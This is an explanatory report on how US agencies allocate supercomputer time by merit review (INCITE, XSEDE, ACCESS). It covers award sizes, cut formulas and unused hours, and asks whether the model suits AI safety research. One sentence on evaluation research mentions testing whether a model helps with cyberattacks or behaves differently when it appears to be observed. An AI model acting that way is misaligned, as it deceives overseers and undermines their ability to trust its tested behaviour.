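# Merit-review allocation of national supercomputer time as a model for AI safety compute

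## What is an allocation of supercomputer time?

An allocation is a fixed amount of time on a shared computer, which the computer's operator grants to a research project for a set period. Governments that pay for large scientific computers mostly give this time away instead of selling it. Researchers write proposals, experts assess their scientific quality and likely impact in a process called merit review, and the successful teams receive hours on the machine. US programs have worked this way since the mid-1980s. The US Department of Energy (DOE) allocates time through INCITE, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) does so through ACCESS, which replaced XSEDE. In Europe, the partnership PRACE also allocated time by merit review.

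The practice of allocating supercomputer time developed around simulation in fields such as cosmology, chemistry and materials science. AI safety researchers have only recently started using it.

### The NSF centers and the case against a price

American universities had very little access to supercomputers in the early 1980s. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that aerospace companies, oil companies and military researchers used them daily, but that most university scientists could not. Larry Smarr, an astrophysicist at the University of Illinois, ended up using an American-made Cray 1 in West Germany, which he called "somewhat ironic" in Time's *Matriculating at Supercomputer U*. The mathematician Peter Lax had already chaired a government panel on the subject, and its *Report of the Panel on Large-Scale Computing in Science and Engineering* (1982) was one of several studies that informed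 what NSF did next.

NSF set up its supercomputer centers program in 1984, according to *Report of the Task Force on the Future of the NSF Supercomputer Centers Program* (Bement, Kollman and colleagues, 1995). It first bought over 5,000 hours on other organizations' machines for more than 200 projects at 80 institutions. Four university centers followed in 1985 and a fifth in 1986. The centers formed peer-review boards to divide up the time, and XSEDE (2018) dates its own merit review to those years in its manual for reviewers.

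NSF's original argument for allocating supercomputer time rather than charging for it was that some important problems needed the fastest computers available, academics had no access to them, and the machines were too expensive not to share. A research group can buy a workstation out of a grant, but it can't buy a tenth of a supercomputer unless someone has already pooled the money for the whole machine.

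By 1995 critics were complaining that "free" hours distorted research, because a scientist might use a distant supercomputer only because it cost the grant nothing, even if a cheaper local machine or another graduate student would have helped the research more. Some proposed a currency, nicknamed green stamps, that NSF's research divisions would award with their grants and researchers would spend at whichever center served them best. In some versions, the stamps would eventually turn into cash.

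Bement and colleagues liked the aims, which included closer ties between computing and the scientific disciplines. But they feared that cash would tempt researchers into short-term purchases that were individually sensible but together left the shared machines short of money, and they left stamps out of their recommendations. They found little evidence about the distortion itself. Their own fear was no better tested, although academics had had almost no access before NSF pooled the money. They also conceded that the program distorted research on purpose. From the beginning, NSF made the time attractive to draw scientists toward computation as a method, though not necessarily toward particular topics.

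The DOE Office of Science defines a user facility as one that is open to users of any nationality or institution, allocates its resources by merit review, and charges nothing for non-proprietary work that the user intends to publish. Users pay the full cost of proprietary work.

### How time differs from money

An allocation provides only running time and storage on a particular machine, so a team can't use it to hire a student, as it could with a grant of money. INCITE considers applicants ineligible unless they can show that all their other resources, including salaries, were committed before they applied. A team therefore usually has to win two competitions, one for money and one for computer time. Grantees were already complaining of "double jeopardy" in 1995, and Bement and colleagues agreed that the risk was real in this sense.

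Nobody can save an idle hour on a supercomputer for next year, so operators take hours back from projects that fall behind. Under its *Pullback Policy*, Argonne National Laboratory's computing facility (ALCF) may remove up to 30 percent of an INCITE project's unused balance if the project has used less than 10 percent of its time by May 1. A project that began the year with 1,000,000 node-hours (defined below) and had used 80,000 could lose up to 276,000 of the remaining 920,000. On September 1 the limit rises to 75 percent for projects that have still used less than 10 percent of their time. ALCF decides each case after talking to the project's leaders.

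Many projects use their hours slowly. *Allocation Reductions*, from NERSC, the DOE's computing center in Berkeley, reports that on April 1, 2024, only 27 percent of projects were on pace to use at least 90 percent of their initial award by the end of the year, while 7 percent had already used that much. Some projects had hours to spare while others had few left. The DOE has since tightened the rule for one of its programs, ALCC. Under the DOE Office of Science's *Allocation Reduction Information*, an ALCC project that has used less than 10 percent of its hours by November 1, 2026 loses a quarter of what remains.

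A team with an allocation still has to wait its turn on the machine. Users submit jobs to a batch queue, a waiting list from which a scheduler starts jobs when enough of the machine is free. If jobs ran strictly in order of arrival, nodes would sit idle while a very large job waited for enough of them to become free. Schedulers fill these gaps with small, short jobs, which is called backfilling. They can also favor some jobs over others. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF), which runs the Frontier supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, has a mandate to devote much of the machine to very large jobs. A job that requests 5,645 or more nodes on Frontier therefore enters the queue as if it had already waited eight days, according to OLCF's *Frontier User Guide*.

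### Node-hours and GPU-hours

A node is a unit of a supercomputer that usually holds several processors, and a node-hour is one hour's use of one node. OLCF charges each job as follows:

node-hours = nodes requested × (end time − start time)

Node-hours count how many nodes a job takes and for how long, regardless of how heavily it uses them. A job that takes six nodes for one hour uses six node-hours of the allocation, even if it runs on only two processor cores per node.

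AI researchers more often count in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one hour's use of one graphics processor, the chip most used for AI. Converting 1,000,000 Frontier node-hours takes three steps:

1. Each Frontier node holds 4 AMD MI250X modules.
2. Each module contains 2 graphics dies, and Frontier's scheduler treats each die as a separate GPU, so a node has 4 × 2 = 8 GPUs.
3. 1,000,000 node-hours × 8 GPUs per node = 8,000,000 GPU-hours.

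The answer depends on what the second step counts as a GPU. On LUMI, a European supercomputer in Finland with the same MI250X modules, each whole module counts as one GPU. By that count, the same million node-hours come to 4,000,000 GPU-hours, although the hardware and the work it can do are unchanged.

Frontier has 9,856 nodes, so a million node-hours would occupy the entire machine for a little over four days, or 114 nodes for a year. In its policies for 2026, INCITE (2024) expected to give Frontier projects between 500,000 and 2 million node-hours each, so an award of a million is ordinary at this level.

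Even when hours are counted the same way, an hour on one chip is not worth the same as an hour on another. Chips differ in memory, in how fast they pass data to neighboring chips, and in speed, which also depends on the type of arithmetic. Many scientific simulations need high-precision numbers, while AI training mostly uses much lower precision, so a chip that is excellent for simulations may be mediocre for AI training. Operators use exchange rates to account for these differences. Illinois Computes' *DeltaAI*, a page on a University of Illinois machine built for AI, equates 11,250 hours on Nvidia's H100 chip with roughly 22,500 hours on the older A100. Rates on the neighboring machine, Delta, are based on the relative cost of each GPU, according to NCSA's *Delta Allocations*. ACCESS's *Credit Exchange and Calculator* describes a system in which researchers receive general credits and trade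 them for hours at a rate fixed for each machine. All these rates are averages, so a model too big for one chip's memory may run badly on a machine whose rate seems favorable.

### Who gets the hours

Almost every program receives requests for more time than it has. Oversubscription is the ratio of time requested to time available. If teams ask for 3 million node-hours and the operator has 1 million, the ratio is three. Bement and colleagues put it at two or more for the NSF centers in 1995. It had reached three at NERSC by 2003, the year INCITE began there, according to NERSC's *50 Years of Supercomputing for Science*. The ratio is a rough guide to need, because applicants who expect a cut have a reason to ask for extra time.

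Programs evaluate requests in two ways. In merit review, reviewers judge whether the science is worth doing. In a technical assessment, reviewers, usually computing staff, judge whether the project can run well on the machine it requests, relying heavily on test runs. Programs combine the two differently. INCITE will not make an award on technical readiness alone. XSEDE's reviewers took the science as settled if a national funder had already reviewed and supported it, and concentrated on the methods, the plan and the efficient use of the machine.

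Mission priority, unlike either check, considers what the research is for. It gives preference to proposals because they serve a goal set by a government or funder. The DOE allocates time on the same computers both with and without mission priority. Its 2027 call for INCITE proposals, which OLCF announced in *DOE's INCITE program seeks proposals for 2027 to advance science and engineering*, offered up to 60 percent of the node-hours on Frontier and on Argonne's Aurora. INCITE proposals need not fit the department's mission. Another 30 percent normally goes through ALCC, which looks for science "aligned with DOE mission." The remaining 10 percent is discretionary time, which a computing center's director may grant without a full competition.

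A government can also reserve capacity, which means setting aside machine time in advance for a named body or purpose, outside the competition. The DOE Office of Science's *Office of Science Designation of a User Facility Memo* allows for this and gives the example of a share kept for a laboratory's own research. Reserved capacity is a much bigger commitment than a reservation on Frontier, in which OLCF blocks off some nodes for a few hours. OLCF charges the project for the whole window and cancels the reservation if more than half of the nodes sit idle for over 30 minutes.

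### AI safety research and its demand for computing

AI safety research aims to make AI systems do what people intend and to keep them from causing serious harm, whether by accident or through misuse. Reviewers would soon find it hard to decide which proposals count as safety, because some work has more than one use. For example, getting a model to follow instructions more reliably may serve safety, but it also makes the model a better product.

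At least three kinds of safety research use computing power, each in a different way. Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Researchers run the model on many inputs, record its internal signals and look for patterns that explain its behavior, so they need the model's trained parameters and often a lot of storage. Evaluation tests what a model can do and what it tends to do, such as whether it will help with a cyberattack or behave differently when it appears to be under observation. Most of the computing time goes to running a finished model thousands of times. Training experiments change the data or the method and compare the resulting models. They can need the most computing time of the three because one comparison takes several training runs. For example, testing two ways of filtering the data three times each, to rule out luck, takes six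 runs.

Companies have far more of this computing power than universities do, which is the usual argument for providing it publicly. In January 2024 NSF and the White House science office launched the pilot of a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers computing time, with a particular focus on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, counted about 29,000 GPUs in the pilot's initial machines that year, most of them in Summit, an older supercomputer due to retire in October 2024. For AI work, they were equivalent to roughly 5,000 H100s. Outside estimates at the time had Meta and Microsoft each buying more than 150,000 H100s, or thirty times as many. The hours the pilot allocated would have been enough to train a model like GPT-3.5 once, but too few to train GPT-4.

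These figures are from 2024, and they compare unlike things, since companies use much of their hardware to serve customers. They also measure who can train a large model, which most interpretability and evaluation work does not require. CSET left open how far the pilot would close the gap. The case for safety compute, meaning computing power provided for research meant to make AI systems safer, therefore rests on more than the size of the gap. Supporters can point out that companies may neglect research with no commercial return, which was one of the reasons for the pilot, and that outsiders should not have to borrow a company's computers to check its safety claims.

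If a government accepts that case, allocation is the obvious tool, because the machines, the reviewers and forty years of rules already exist. Its value depends on whether allocation rules can steer research toward a purpose, even though most of them exist to find good science in any field. It also depends on whether safety research suits the existing rules, with their yearly calls for proposals, queues and preference for very large jobs. Meeting one condition does not guarantee the other. A government could reserve a tenth of a supercomputer for safety research and fill every hour of it, yet still fail to serve researchers who needed a different chip or an answer within a week.

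## How does the US Department of Energy's INCITE program choose projects?

INCITE, short for Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment, awards more time than any other program on Frontier and on Aurora, its counterpart at Argonne National Laboratory. Proposals on exploding stars, jet engines and HIV compete for the same machines. INCITE has no mission priority, so it shows how merit review works when reviewers aren't told which subjects to favor.

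### Origins

Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham opened the program on July 31, 2003, by offering 4.5 million processor-hours at NERSC, according to NERSC's *INCITE Program to Allocate Major Department of Energy Office of Science Computing* (2003). The DOE wanted to support a few projects that each needed a very large allocation. Applicants did not need DOE funding, and the department particularly invited proposals from outside the department.

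Berkeley Lab reported that INCITE's first call drew 52 proposals for more than 130 million hours in total. The three winning projects shared 4.9 million hours, about a tenth of the year's time on NERSC's IBM supercomputer. One team simulated the start of a supernova explosion, another studied turbulence in fluids, and the third studied the molecules that protect plants from absorbing too much light.

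*The First Two Years of the INCITE Program*, by the DOE Office of Science, reports that the photosynthesis team's code became ten times faster and could handle systems four times larger. It also reports that the turbulence team ran the largest simulation of its kind in the United States, which the department credited to help from consultants and favorable system policies as well as the computer time itself. These are the department's accounts of its own winners, and it did not check how the 49 rejected teams fared.

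In 2004 the DOE set up its Leadership Computing Facility, with centers at Argonne and Oak Ridge. *ALCF Resources and Argonne Initiatives in AI for Science* (Martin, 2024) describes its machines as 10 to 100 times more powerful than those typically available for open science. INCITE expanded beyond NERSC and in 2006 first considered proposals from private companies, according to *DOE's Office of Science Awards 18 Million Hours of Supercomputing Time* (DOE Office of Science). INCITE now awards time only at Argonne and Oak Ridge.

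### How the DOE divides the machines

INCITE receives up to 60 percent of the time, and the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC) receives 10 to 30 percent of the time on each machine for its 2026–27 year, according to insideHPC's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025). The directors of the two centers allocate the rest at their discretion.

The directors' share therefore depends on ALCC's. If INCITE uses its full 60 percent, the directors have between 10 and 30 percent left to grant. The DOE's usual figure for this discretionary time is 10 percent, but in October 2024 Martin said Argonne divided its time into 60 percent for INCITE, 20 percent for ALCC and 20 percent for the director, twice the usual discretionary share.

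All these shares refer to "allocatable" time, which is well below the machine's theoretical maximum. Frontier's 9,856 nodes would supply about 86 million node-hours a year if they all ran continuously. The awards in INCITE's 2026 fact sheets total 37.6 million node-hours on Frontier, or 44 percent of that maximum. If those awards make up 60 percent of the allocatable time, the center is planning on roughly 63 million node-hours in all. Maintenance, failures and idle nodes presumably account for most of the gap between 63 million and 86 million.

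### Test runs before the proposal

A team that wanted time in 2027 had to submit its proposal between April 8 and June 15, 2026. It usually had to start working on the machine before it applied, because reviewers look for evidence that the team's code runs well there.

To get that evidence, the team can request discretionary time from either center at any time of year. It first ports the code, adapting it to the machine's processors, and then tunes it for speed. Next it runs scaling tests, which measure how well the code performs as it spreads over more nodes, and includes the results in the proposal as benchmarks. Martin describes discretionary time as a source of rapid allocations for "immediate needs" as well as for preparing projects.

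One example of such evidence comes from Carlo Scalo's group at Purdue University, a 2026 winner that simulates shock waves over the control surfaces of hypersonic aircraft. According to its INCITE fact sheet, the group had tested its code on Aurora and on Polaris, a smaller Argonne machine, and found nearly perfect weak scaling on up to 512 Aurora nodes. In a weak-scaling test, the problem grows in proportion to the number of nodes, and a perfect code takes the same time at every size. The group needed no more than 512 nodes for the aircraft it planned to model, so the test covered the scale of the real run.

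INCITE also accepts development plans instead of benchmarks as evidence of readiness, so a team whose code is unfinished can still apply. Some groups work up to INCITE through other programs. Peter Petreczky's group at Brookhaven National Laboratory, which studies the hot matter that particle colliders produce, ran small versions of its calculations on time from NERSC and ALCC before using INCITE for the large ones. The small runs produced publishable physics, and the group learned from them how much computer time the large ones would need.

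The proposal must explain why the work needs a machine of this class. A team can cite the size of the work, or a need for very large memory, heavy data processing or hardware unavailable elsewhere. INCITE welcomes proposals in which a research community agrees on one strategy for a big problem, but it discourages "umbrella" proposals, which bundle loosely related projects under one title to make a large request.

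### Two reviews and a committee

Review takes about four months. International experts sit on peer-review panels, each covering a different scientific discipline, while staff at the computing centers carry out the technical assessment, as the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility describes. Both groups use different criteria for new proposals and for renewals:

| | New proposals | Renewals |
|---|---|---|
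| Peer panels | Scientific or technical merit; suitability of the method and milestones; the team's qualifications; whether the request for time is reasonable | Whether the team met last year's milestones; whether it is on track for the next ones; any change in scope; scientific or technical merit |
| Computing centers | Technical readiness; whether the requested resources are appropriate | Whether the team met its technical milestones; whether it is on track for the next ones |

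The results go to an awards committee, which consists of INCITE's manager, the directors of the two centers, their directors of science and other senior managers. The committee selects projects from the panels' rankings.

INCITE's main rule is that "potential impact is the predominant determinant for awards." The panels' judgments of merit and impact determine which proposals rank highest. The committee then uses the technical ratings to judge whether each team could use the machine effectively, so a proposal on an important question can presumably still fail if its code isn't ready. INCITE assigns no numerical weights to these criteria, so outsiders cannot tell how often highly ranked proposals fail because of poor technical ratings.

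INCITE also defines impact loosely. It looks for projects that answer a key scientific or technical question or open a new area of research, and leaves the panels to judge which ones do. That works well enough within a discipline, where astrophysicists can compare one supernova proposal with another. But the committee, whose members run the computers, apparently weighs the best supernova proposal against the best battery proposal. The published criteria set no quota for any field, so the committee has some power over the balance between subjects, even in a program without mission priority.

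A project's impact must also come from work that needs one of the program's supercomputers. A study that would change a field but could run on a university cluster is a weak INCITE proposal. In this sense, the program does steer research toward questions that very large computations can answer.

Some applicants mention government goals anyway. Arvind Ramanathan's group at Argonne, which designs proteins to target cancer, describes its project as directly aligned with the DOE's mission in AI-enabled biosciences. Azton Wells, also at Argonne, presents a genome model as a way to advance the department's "strategic missions." Both projects won time for 2026, but the applicants' own summaries are not evidence that reviewers gave them credit for the connection.

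### Annual renewal

An award can run for one, two or three years, but a multiyear project has to pass a review every year. The panel judges a new team on whether its plan is sensible, but the yearly reviews focus on whether the team met its milestones.

Of the 75 fact sheets for 2026, 19 describe renewals. Ron Dror's group at Stanford University, which simulates how drugs act on cell receptors, reported both scientific and technical results when it renewed for 2026. The group had found a previously unobserved shape of an opioid receptor. It had also reduced the memory its simulations needed, so they ran efficiently on more than 20,000 of Frontier's GPUs at once.

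To help each winning project, INCITE assigns it a staff member who knows the machine and has a background in the project's field or a related one. In return, project leaders file periodic reports, answer an annual survey and acknowledge the program in their publications.

### Large awards, small requests and newcomers

For 2027, INCITE again expects to award between 500,000 and 2 million node-hours per project, on Aurora as well as Frontier. Teams that want more must justify it in detail and talk to the program's managers. ExecutiveGov's *DOE INCITE Program Opens 2026 Call for Proposals for Advanced Computing Access* gave a narrower range for 2026, from 500,000 to 1 million, which is closer to what winners received. The fact sheets list 51 awards on Frontier, averaging about 737,000 node-hours. Thirty-five are between 500,000 and 1 million, twelve are smaller and four are larger. Awards on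 Aurora vary more, from 100,000 node-hours to 3 million for AuroraGPT, an Argonne project to build language models for science.

INCITE advises that discretionary time or ALCC may better suit requests that are below 20 percent of the average award on a machine and make no strong case for leadership computing. Based on the 2026 averages, the threshold on Frontier would be about 147,000 node-hours, or nearly 1.2 million GPU-hours by the scheduler's count. A request below that threshold can still be very large by a university's standards.

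The threshold is advisory, and good proposals can fall below it. Anastassia Alexandrova's group at the University of California, Los Angeles, won 150,000 node-hours on Aurora to study catalysts, and no time on any other machine. That was below the threshold of about 163,000 node-hours, or 20 percent of the average Aurora award.

Since 2022 INCITE has committed 10 percent of allocatable time to an early-career track. Applicants must be within ten years of their doctorate and must never have led an INCITE project. Their proposals go through the same peer review and technical assessment as all others, but the committee then considers the meritorious ones separately, so they don't have to outrank proposals from groups with long experience on these machines.

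Fourteen early-career projects won time for 2026, 19 percent of all winning projects. If they received exactly a tenth of INCITE's hours, they averaged about 500,000 node-hours each, compared with roughly a million for the other winners. The track is an example of reserving time for a category of applicant within a merit competition, although the category is based on career stage, not research topic.

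Companies compete on the same terms as universities. Type One Energy, which is designing a fusion power plant, won 1.1 million node-hours on Frontier for 2026, and a JPMorgan Chase team won time on Aurora and Polaris to study a quantum algorithm. To keep its results private, a company must sign a proprietary user agreement and pay. Using proprietary software or data does not by itself require payment.

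Proprietary projects go through the same peer review, but applicants may not put proprietary information in the proposal, so reviewers judge the work without its confidential details. Teams with sensitive code or data must identify it in advance and agree on protections with the center. The centers meet a moderate federal security standard but state that they cannot guarantee zero risk to stored information.

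### The 2026 round

For 2026, INCITE (2025) received 143 proposals requesting more than 141 million node-hours and awarded time to 75 of them, or 52 percent. If the 143 include renewals, and every team that sought renewal got it, 56 of the 124 new proposals succeeded, or 45 percent.

INCITE's announcement gives no total for hours awarded, but the 75 fact sheets add up to about 69.4 million node-hours: 37.6 million on Frontier, 29.3 million on Aurora and 2.4 million on Polaris. By that count, teams received about 49 percent of the hours they requested. The true figure may be slightly higher, because the fact sheets don't cover one award in the announcement, 210,000 node-hours on Polaris for a study of weather extremes.

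Adding node-hours across machines also combines unequal amounts of computing, because an Aurora node has six GPUs and a Polaris node has four older ones. The fact sheets list what each winner received but not what it requested, so the half of the requested hours that was not awarded could reflect rejected proposals, cuts to successful ones, or both.

A success rate of one in two looks high for a program that INCITE calls highly competitive. Much of the selection probably happens before teams apply, when they decide whether their problem is large enough and their code can run on thousands of GPUs. INCITE planned to announce the 2027 awards in November 2026, but a list of winners was not easy to find in early December.

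### How the awards and fields have changed

The early rounds were much harder to win. The DOE Office of Science counted 75 proposals requesting nearly 160 million hours over the first two rounds, so the second drew about 23 proposals requesting less than 30 million hours. Its *What Researchers Are Saying About The INCITE Awards* gives the requests and awards for the next two rounds.

| Year of award | Hours requested | Hours awarded | Share awarded | Projects |
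|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | over 130 million | 4.9 million | under 4% | 3 |
| 2005 | under 30 million | 6.5 million | over 20% | 3 |
| 2006 | 95 million | 18 million | 19% | 15 |
| 2007 | 184 million | 95 million | 52% | 45 |
| 2026 | over 141 million | about 69.4 million | about 49% | 75 |

The first four rows are in processor-hours and the last is in node-hours, so only the percentages and project counts are comparable. The share awarded in 2026 was close to the share in 2007, even though the machines had become much more powerful. Two rounds are weak evidence of a trend, but they suggest that researchers' requests grew along with the computers' power.

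Most of the growth in capacity went into larger awards. In 2008, 55 projects shared 265 million processor-hours, according to the DOE Office of Science's *DOE Awards 265 Million Hours of Supercomputing Time* (2008). insideHPC's *INCITE Awards 4.7 Billion Supercomputing Hours to Spark Innovation* (2012) reported that, less than five years later, 61 projects shared 4.7 billion core-hours (a roughly equivalent unit). The hours grew almost eighteenfold, while the number of projects grew by about a tenth. INCITE kept to its original aim of making a few very large projects possible, though the DOE could have used the new machines to support hundreds of medium-sized ones. The number of projects reached 75 in 2024, a record at the time according to Argonne National Laboratory's *INCITE program awards supercomputing time to 75 high-impact projects*, and rose to 81 in 2025 before returning to 75.

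The six projects in the first two rounds covered supernovae, turbulence, photosynthesis, the disks of gas around young stars and black holes, combustion, and protein folding. Berkeley Lab's *DOE INCITE Program Awards Large Allocations at NERSC* also lists fusion, climate change and accelerator design among the 2007 awards at NERSC. INCITE still supports most of these subjects. Physics, including astrophysics and fusion, accounts for 26 of the 75 fact sheets for 2026 and 41 percent of the hours. Biology and medicine have grown from one protein project in 2005 to 15 projects. Materials science has 12, engineering 11, chemistry seven, and earth science and computer science two each.

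The growing use of AI is the clearest change. The DOE's descriptions of the first six projects do not mention machine learning. By 2025, Argonne National Laboratory's *INCITE program awards supercomputing time to 81 high-impact projects* listed language models for science alongside drug discovery and cosmology. In the 2026 round, 14 of the 75 project titles mention AI, machine learning, or foundation or language models, and those projects received 21 percent of the hours. The titles understate how many projects use AI, because several other teams use machine learning as one step in a simulation.

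In 2005, a team led by Jacqueline Chen of Sandia National Laboratories used INCITE time to simulate flames in which fuel and oxygen start out separate, to provide a benchmark for future theory and experiment. For 2026, Chen won 400,000 node-hours on Frontier to simulate combustion in hypersonic engines, and her team also plans to share the data to help train AI models for science. Randy Churchill's group at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory will run more than a million simulations of turbulence in fusion plasmas, mainly to train a surrogate, an AI model that imitates the simulation with a fraction of the computation.

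INCITE classes 13 of the 14 projects with AI in their titles under physics, biology, chemistry, materials science or engineering, and only AuroraGPT under computer science. Projects in the program therefore use AI mostly as a tool for other sciences, and very few study AI systems themselves, as safety research does.

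## How did the US National Science Foundation share time through XSEDE and ACCESS?

INCITE gives very large awards to about 75 projects a year. The NSF's program, XSEDE (the Extreme Science and Engineering Discovery Environment), gave smaller awards to many more. More than 2,000 projects were typically active in a year, according to XSEDE's manual of practices for its staff (2019). XSEDE ran from 2011 until 2022, when ACCESS replaced it. Universities and their computing centers ran the machines, mostly with NSF money, and XSEDE, which owned no computers, held one competition for time on all of them.

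Neither XSEDE nor ACCESS has favored particular subjects. NSF has had a less direct influence on who gets computing time, through the research grants it awards and a preference for its own grantees when requests exceed the time available.

### Types of allocation

XSEDE's projects did about 95 percent of their computing under research allocations. To get one, a team had to write a full proposal, and XSEDE accepted proposals four times a year. A team that had applied could ask for up to 10 percent of its request before the official start date.

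Startup allocations were much smaller, and most teams used one to test their code and collect the performance data that a research proposal required. Staff at the center that ran the machine reviewed these requests, and XSEDE aimed to answer within ten business days. It normally approved any startup request from an eligible researcher. Educational allocations worked much the same way, except that instructors had to send a syllabus and explain how much time the class would need.

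XSEDE also gave time to Campus Champions, people at universities who helped local researchers get started on the national machines. It checked only that the applicant belonged to the Champions program. Each Champion received roughly the amount of a startup allocation on most of XSEDE's machines at once.

### The committee and its criteria

About 60 volunteer computational scientists served three-year terms on the XSEDE Resource Allocation Committee, which reviewed the research proposals. Between 40 and 50 of them attended each quarterly meeting. The committee had more reviewers for fields with many proposals, such as chemistry and materials research, than for economics, which had few.

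Larger requests received more scrutiny. Two of XSEDE's own computing experts usually handled requests below about 1 million core-hours (a core-hour is one hour's use of one processor core). Requests of 10 million or more went to three to five reviewers, and the whole committee then discussed them. Smaller groups, organized by field, handled the requests in between.

Reviewers applied three criteria: whether the methods suited the research question, whether the planned computations were necessary and sufficient to answer it, and whether the project would use the machine efficiently. They could reject a proposal outright if it lacked data on the code's performance, or if it did not say which other computers the team could use and why those were unsuitable.

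Reviewers did not reassess the science if a national funder had already reviewed and supported it. Instead, XSEDE asked them in its reviewers' manual to check that the requested computing served the grant's objectives, that its scale matched the funding, and that the grant paid for enough people to do the work. If a team had no such grant, the committee assessed the project's scientific merit.

This rule reduced the "double jeopardy" that grantees had complained about in 1995, because a team no longer had to persuade two panels that its question was worth asking. It also left the choice of subjects mostly to the funders. An agency that wanted more research on a topic could award more grants for it, and XSEDE would then treat the scientific merit of those projects as settled. But the committee could not easily favor the more important of two funded projects, even when both teams wanted time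 on the same scarce machine.

XSEDE told reviewers to ignore how much computer time was available. They learned the amount only after finishing their individual reviews, and they were not supposed to cut a request just to fit the supply. XSEDE reported to NSF the total that reviewers recommended as a measure of real need, which is more reliable than the total that applicants requested.

The committee still cut requests heavily. *Innovation Under Resource Constraints* (Boudou and McKeon, 2024) studied 711 projects that won time between 2015 and 2022. On average, these projects requested 61.5 million service units, XSEDE's common measure of computing time. Reviewers recommended 41.7 million, and the projects received 35.7 million. The reviewers' cuts were therefore more than three times as large as the later cuts for lack of supply. About 70 percent of proposals succeeded in a given round,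 and most of the others succeeded in a later one.

### What happened when recommendations exceeded supply

HPCwire reported that at one March meeting, XSEDE awarded 324 million hours to 150 projects after receiving requests for 917 million. XSEDE valued the awarded hours at $16.2 million, or five cents each.

After each meeting, XSEDE staff and representatives of the computing centers compared the committee's recommendations with the time available on each machine. The committee took no part in this step. The staff first moved some or all of a project's time to a less busy machine if the project could run equally well there. They converted the hours using each machine's score on LINPACK, a standard test of how fast a computer solves systems of equations. At the 2019 rates, 1,000 node-hours on Stampede2, a large machine in Texas, became about 23,300 core-hours on Comet in San Diego.

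If the machines were still oversubscribed, the staff reduced the awards with a formula that NSF had approved. For severe shortages it can be written as:

award = (1 − G) × (Rn + 0.5 × Ro) × size factor

Rn is the part of the recommended time that is for NSF-funded work, and Ro is the part for work with other funding. G is the general cut, which a spreadsheet solves for so that the awards add up to the available time. This version of the formula applies when G is at least one third. The size factor cuts large awards more than small ones, but XSEDE's manual does not fully define it, so the example below sets it to 1.

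Suppose reviewers recommend 400,000 core-hours for each of three projects, but 540,000 are available on the machine. NSF funds all of project A, half of project B and none of project C.

1. Time that NSF supports counts in full and other time counts half. A therefore counts as 400,000, B as 300,000 and C as 200,000, which makes 900,000.
2. The supply is 540,000, so 1 − G = 540,000 ÷ 900,000 = 0.6, and G is 0.4.
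3. Each project receives 0.6 of its counted time.

| Project | Recommended core-hours | NSF's share of funding | Award | Share of recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400,000 | 100% | 240,000 | 60% |
| B | 400,000 | 50% | 180,000 | 45% |
| C | 400,000 | 0% | 120,000 | 30% |

An equal cut would have given each project 180,000 core-hours. The preference for NSF's grantees moves 60,000 core-hours from C to A, although the reviewers thought both needed the same amount. This preference depends on who paid for the research, not on its subject, so it isn't quite mission priority. But a funder could use the same arithmetic to favor a subject by counting time for that work in full and other time at half.

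For milder shortages, the formula in the manual has a factor of 2 in place of 0.5. Taken literally, it would give projects without NSF money more time than reviewers recommended, so it is probably a misprint. XSEDE may have meant to cut their time by 2G instead of G. The two formulas would then agree when G is one third, with both leaving these projects a third of their recommended time.

XSEDE did not apply the formula to very small awards. Reviewers could also ask for an exemption if they had already cut a project so far that any further reduction would keep it from meeting any of its objectives.

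These cuts also produced some of the best evidence on how computing time affects research. It is usually hard to tell whether extra time makes a project productive or promising projects receive more time. Under XSEDE, two similar projects could receive different shares of their recommended time because one applied when the machines were busier. Boudou and McKeon compared such projects, adjusting for the amount recommended, NSF's share of the funding, the field and the year. Projects received 90 percent of their recommended time on average, but a tenth received 59 percent or less.

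Projects that received 10 percentage points more of their recommended time published about 15 percent more papers. Their papers also covered newer and less popular topics. Journal quality did not change, though each project's least-cited paper tended to receive fewer citations.

The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. In a second version of the analysis, Boudou and McKeon used hours awarded instead of the share of the recommendation, and found that 1 percent more time was associated with about 0.6 percent more papers. For a typical project, this means that raising the share of the recommendation by 10 percentage points would go along with roughly 7 percent more papers, half the main estimate. Both versions exclude projects with no identifiable papers, so they can't show how often a cut stopped a project from publishing anything.

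### How much time went unused

Teams did not always use the time they won. Simakov, White and colleagues (2018), in *A Workload Analysis of NSF's Innovative HPC Resources Using XDMoD*, examined about six years of records from NSF's machines. XDMoD, a tool first built to audit XSEDE, collects data on the jobs that users run. The researchers stopped their analysis of allocations at the end of 2016, five and a half years after XSEDE began, so that awards would not look unused merely because they were new.

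In that time, XSEDE projects and those remaining from its predecessor held 13,226 allocations worth 7.9 billion service units. A service unit was one core-hour on almost every machine. The table combines three categories of large research allocation that Simakov and colleagues listed separately, and its last row includes a few minor types.

| Type | Allocations | Wholly unused | Service units awarded | Share of units used |
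|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large research | 4,134 | 9% | 7,017 million | 94% |
| Startup | 5,447 | 28% | 330 million | 67% |
| Campus Champions | 3,273 | 77% | 268 million | 9% |
| Educational | 525 | 24% | 32 million | 60% |
| All | 13,226 | 35% | 7,921 million | 89% |

More than a third of allocations were never used, but only 11 percent of the allocated time went unused. The largest 1 percent of allocations accounted for over a third of the time, and their holders used 97 percent of it.

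The Campus Champions' figure looks so poor partly because the researchers counted each combination of a project and a machine as a separate allocation. A Champion who received time on ten machines and helped colleagues on two of them would be counted as having eight unused allocations. Simakov and colleagues attributed the low use partly to these awards being open-ended. A Champion needs time available when a colleague asks to try a machine, and nobody can predict which machine that will be.

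The Champions left about 244 million service units unused, over a quarter of all unused time. Large research projects had a much better record of using their time, but they left about 450 million units unused because they started with far more.

If an allocation's holder doesn't use the time, the scheduler gives the nodes to somebody else, so unused allocations don't mean that the computers stood idle. Simakov and colleagues estimated that the machines would have had to be 10 to 20 percent bigger to start 95 percent of the waiting jobs immediately, so there was plenty of other work to run.

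XSEDE refused to award more time than a machine could supply, because overbooking made the queues longer for everyone. Hours awarded to a team that never used them therefore couldn't go to projects that the formula had cut. Teams left 11 percent of awarded time unused, and the final cuts removed a roughly similar share, about 14 percent of recommended time, in Boudou and McKeon's later sample. XSEDE might have avoided some of those cuts by awarding extra time to offset the amount it expected to go unused.

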